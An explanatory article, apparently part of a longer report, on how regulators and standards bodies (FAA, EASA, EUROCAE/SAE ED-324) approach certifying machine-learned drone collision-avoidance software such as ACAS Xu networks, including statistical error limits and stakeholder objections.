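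Commenters objected to making crewed aircraft yield to drones, and many argued that rules which vary from one area to another would confuse pilots. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight) reports that more than half of the first round of comments concerned right of way. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the consultation for two weeks. It asked what alternatives to ADS-B Out exist, how they compare with it, how soon manufacturers could sell them, and whether they could preserve a pilot's anonymity. Some participants suggested portable devices for aircraft without installed transmitters. If their pilots agreed to carry them, fewer aircraft would fly without broadcasting their position, which would remove much of the dispute. A reader who replied to the AVweb report gave one reason for reluctance, arguing that pilots accused of violating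 ADS-B rules have no effective defence.

Even when the rule requires a crewed aircraft to yield, the safer model for optimizing a drone's avoidance policy is an intruder that takes no avoiding action, because a pilot who has not seen the drone will not turn. If the model assumed that a crewed aircraft was more likely to turn away when its pilot had a duty to yield, dynamic programming would produce a policy that delayed the drone's manoeuvre. This would repeat the weakness of the joint ACAS X policy, which relied on the other aircraft to do its part.

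AVweb reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

### Why existing standards do not fit learned software

Part 108 concerns what an aircraft must do. A developer who uses machine learning also has to satisfy the software standards, which assume that engineers write down the intended behaviour and then implement it. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries, set up a joint committee on this problem. Its first product, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assesses whether the current standards for software, hardware and whole systems are compatible with machine learning. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning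 Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), the committee concluded that the existing methods are not enough on their own.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain that a neural network learns its behaviour from training data, so there may be no written requirement for a particular output. Even where a requirement exists, an engineer cannot trace it to individual weights, because no single weight implements it.

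Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. In an ordinary program, coverage shows whether the tests have missed a branch of an if-then rule. A network's program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test can produce 100% coverage, which makes the figure nearly useless. A look-up table has much the same weakness, since a few tests can run all of its code while reading hardly any of its entries.

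*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report in the US transport department's library, names collision avoidance as an area where machine learning shows great potential. Its abstract adds that it is still uncertain how to certify such applications with confidence.

### What ED-324 / ARP6983 would add

The joint committee is writing a standard to fill the gap, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It would apply to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the processing of their inputs and outputs. Everything around the constituent would remain under the existing standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main activities, which would work roughly as follows for a network that copies the ACAS Xu turn table:

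1. The developer writes requirements for the constituent and defines its operating domain, the conditions in which it must work. Here the domain would include the permitted ranges of distance, speed and the other inputs.
2. The developer shows that the data for training, validation and testing are correct, complete and representative of that domain.
3. The developer designs and trains the network, and records enough detail to identify how each version arose.
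4. The developer verifies the trained network against its requirements. This includes showing that it generalizes, which means that it also performs well on inputs absent from its training data.
5. The developer shows that the version for the aircraft's processor performs like the trained one. DO-178C then covers the resulting software.

The second step is unusually easy for the ACAS Xu networks, because the table supplies an answer at every grid point. The fourth step is harder, because a developer who trains on all 120 million points has none left for an independent test. The developer can hold some points back or test between the grid points, but testing between them requires first deciding whether the right answer there comes from interpolation or from the nearest point.

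Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the European guidance calls for quantifiable limits on generalization error. A simple limit comes from statistics. Suppose that a developer tests a finished network on n states, drawn independently from the traffic it will meet, and that a fraction e of its advisories are wrong. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most

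e + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

For a million tests, the second term is about 0.12 percentage points. If all million advisories are correct, a tighter calculation lowers the limit on the error rate to 3 ÷ n, or three errors per million advisories.

Even the sharper limit is weak for collision avoidance. A one-minute encounter involves about 60 advisories, so up to 180 encounters per million could contain a wrong one. In simulation, the ACAS Xu table itself had about 147 NMACs per million encounters. Most wrong advisories would not cause an NMAC, but the limit alone cannot exclude a large increase in risk. The limit also depends on drawing test states from real traffic, so an error in the encounter model undermines both the limit and a simulated risk ratio.

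According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, the first edition would cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The model must not change after training. The draft also applies only where the safety assessment requires assurance level C or lower. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, the two most critical.

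Publication has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee was aiming for June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee had planned the collection of worked examples for the second quarter of 2026, and its target is now June 2027.

A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning also has a 2027 target, so the first edition does not cover avoidance policies learned this way. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments, to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. The task resembles the 2016 drone problem, but avoiding an intruder is much easier for a wheeled vehicle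 because it can stop.

### EASA's proposals on trustworthiness

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general requirements for AI before it approves many applications. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal would create a common framework for later use in individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was moving towards requirements for those areas by September 2026.

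In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) expects developers to define the system's intended function and operating domain, justify their choice of data, show that the system generalizes and is robust, and monitor it in service. The agency also classifies AI by the human role. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention.

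An unmanned aircraft that avoids traffic automatically would probably be at Level 3, unless a remote pilot supervises it. The pilot would need a realistic chance to intervene, because with a radio-link delay like that in the Global Hawk simulations, a pilot could do little to correct a late advisory. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA (2026) only recently brought Level 3 and reinforcement learning into its guidance, through a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. It released the draft in June, with comments due by 12 August. A year earlier, Bezzecchi and colleagues had reported that EASA would at first accept only offline supervised learning and exclude components at criticality levels A and B. Including Level 3 and reinforcement learning in draft guidance does not remove those limits. For now, a learned policy that flies an unmanned aircraft away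 from traffic could exceed the limits on training method, autonomy and criticality all at once.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will not lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. This weakens any claim that a network deserves lighter scrutiny because a trusted rule surrounds it. A developer would have to show that the surrounding parts prevent the network's errors from causing harm. The run-time monitors of ASTM F3269 are intended to provide that protection, and EASA is exploring monitors as a means of compliance.

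### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize it, the agency favours existing methods wherever they work and starts with minor functions. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and limits the first approvals to learned ones. It also suggests using unmanned aircraft and cargo flights for early experience, because they put fewer people at risk. That reasoning is weaker for collision avoidance, since the aircraft in the drone's path may carry passengers.

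In an early test case, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. The company and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle novel questions in a particular project. The FAA did not relax its usual assurance requirements to accommodate the network.

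Like the ACAS Xu networks, the Collins network replaces a larger conventional computation that can supply correct answers for tests. But the Collins function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation without danger. The agreement shows that a network can pass through the existing process, but it doesn't settle how much more evidence a network would need if its errors could cause a collision. Cofer, who co-wrote the account of this case, works for Collins.

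The FAA also expects developers to set requirements for characteristics such as how closely the model matches the expected output, its behaviour outside the operating domain, its expected error and confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. The ACAS Xu networks would do poorly on some of these, because they often differ from the table on turns and, at some points, are sensitive to small input changes.

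### The same obligations for a table, a tuned rule and a network

The table shows how the main obligations apply to three kinds of controller: the standard ACAS X table, the 2016 rule with an optimizer that adjusts D, and a neural network. "Existing" means a developer can use established methods, even if the work takes a long time. The classification is a judgement about the methods, since no authority has ruled on the three together.

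| Obligation | ACAS X table | Rule with tuned D | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the program to its requirements | Existing | Existing | Existing for the arithmetic |
| Show that the stored numbers are right | Existing for a manufacturer, who compares them with the standard | New, because nothing states the right D | New, except where the network copies a table |
| Show correct behaviour between samples | Existing, with tests between grid points | New for the choice of D | New, using proofs or statistical limits |
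| Stay within the operating domain | Existing, by checking the grid limits | Existing for the range of D; new for gaps in the sampled states | New where the data leave gaps within the permitted ranges |
| Preserve behaviour on the aircraft's processor | Existing | Existing, with checks where two values of D nearly tie | New methods for rounding and conversion |
| Show safety over a whole encounter | Existing simulation and searches | The same, with changes of D | The same, with a search for unexpected inputs |

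The ACAS X table looks easiest partly because RTCA and the regulators have already done the hardest work. A company that computed its own table for a new kind of drone would have no approved numbers to compare it with, and the word "existing" in the second row would no longer apply.

The tuned rule is harder to classify. Its geometry is ordinary software, and a tester can confirm that D never leaves the permitted list. But the 1,813 weights that select D could count as either a data file, like the ACAS X table, or a learned model. There is some reason to call them a learned model, because the computer fits them to sampled states by regression. However, the regression targets come from the method's own earlier estimates instead of examples with known answers, so the method is closer to reinforcement learning than to the supervised learning that ED-324 would cover.

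The label would matter less if a safety argument held for every possible sequence of D, because the safety assessment might then assign the weights a lower level. Without that argument, having a trusted rule around the weights does not justify treating them less strictly.

Neural networks differ most in whether they copy a table or learn a policy directly. A copied table serves as a reference for the correct behaviour, but the developer of a directly learned policy has to state that behaviour in some other way, such as properties that a verifier can check or a limit that a monitor can enforce.

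Tables and networks also handle inputs outside their domain differently. Interpolation in a table cannot produce a score outside the range of its stored values. A network's scores have no such limit and can grow steadily as an input moves beyond the training data. A range check on each input catches the simple cases but misses combinations in which every input looks normal by itself, such as two ordinary speeds and an ordinary geometry that never appeared together in training.

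### Complaints about the drafts

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firm limits on what regulators accept. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and says that labelling a system as AI does not justify less control or understanding. Taken literally, this standard would exclude most neural networks from the functions the association has in mind. It could also cause trouble for the ACAS X table, because an engineer can trace each advisory to the stored costs but often can't explain those costs without repeating the optimization. Requiring explanations only from software labelled as AI would be hard to defend.

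Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different concern about ED-324, which is that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. A developer could follow and document every step and still install a network that makes bad decisions. The ACAS Xu research supports this concern. It also shows that tests of the finished model that look at one moment at a time can miss NMACs like those Bak and Tran found. Process evidence is still useful, because tests never cover every input and careful control of the data can prevent errors that the tests would miss.

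*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that the European guidance is too general to apply and gives only limited help in turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a network. A drone developer would have to turn a statement such as "flies near small airfields" into a range of intruder speeds and turn rates, and then into training data and tests. An early error would make all the later evidence apply to the wrong traffic.

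Manufacturers worry more about cost and delay. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that separate American and European processes would duplicate work and probably make machine learning too expensive to use. They recommend that both authorities accept a common standard and recognize each other's findings. EASA is also concerned about timing and wants ED-324 ready in time to support its own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues' employers would benefit from a cheaper route, but duplicated work does cost money and does not by itself make anyone safer.

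For collision avoidance, the limit at level C is probably the strictest part of the first edition if a safety assessment puts the function above that level. The limit is reasonable for policies that have no independent reference, because there is little operating experience and Bak and Tran easily found NMACs in the ACAS Xu prototypes. It is harder to justify for a network that a developer has shown to match an approved table in every state, including the scores that ACAS X uses, because such a network adds little uncertainty about which advisory the aircraft will receive. However, nobody has yet demonstrated such a complete match for a full ACAS Xu system.
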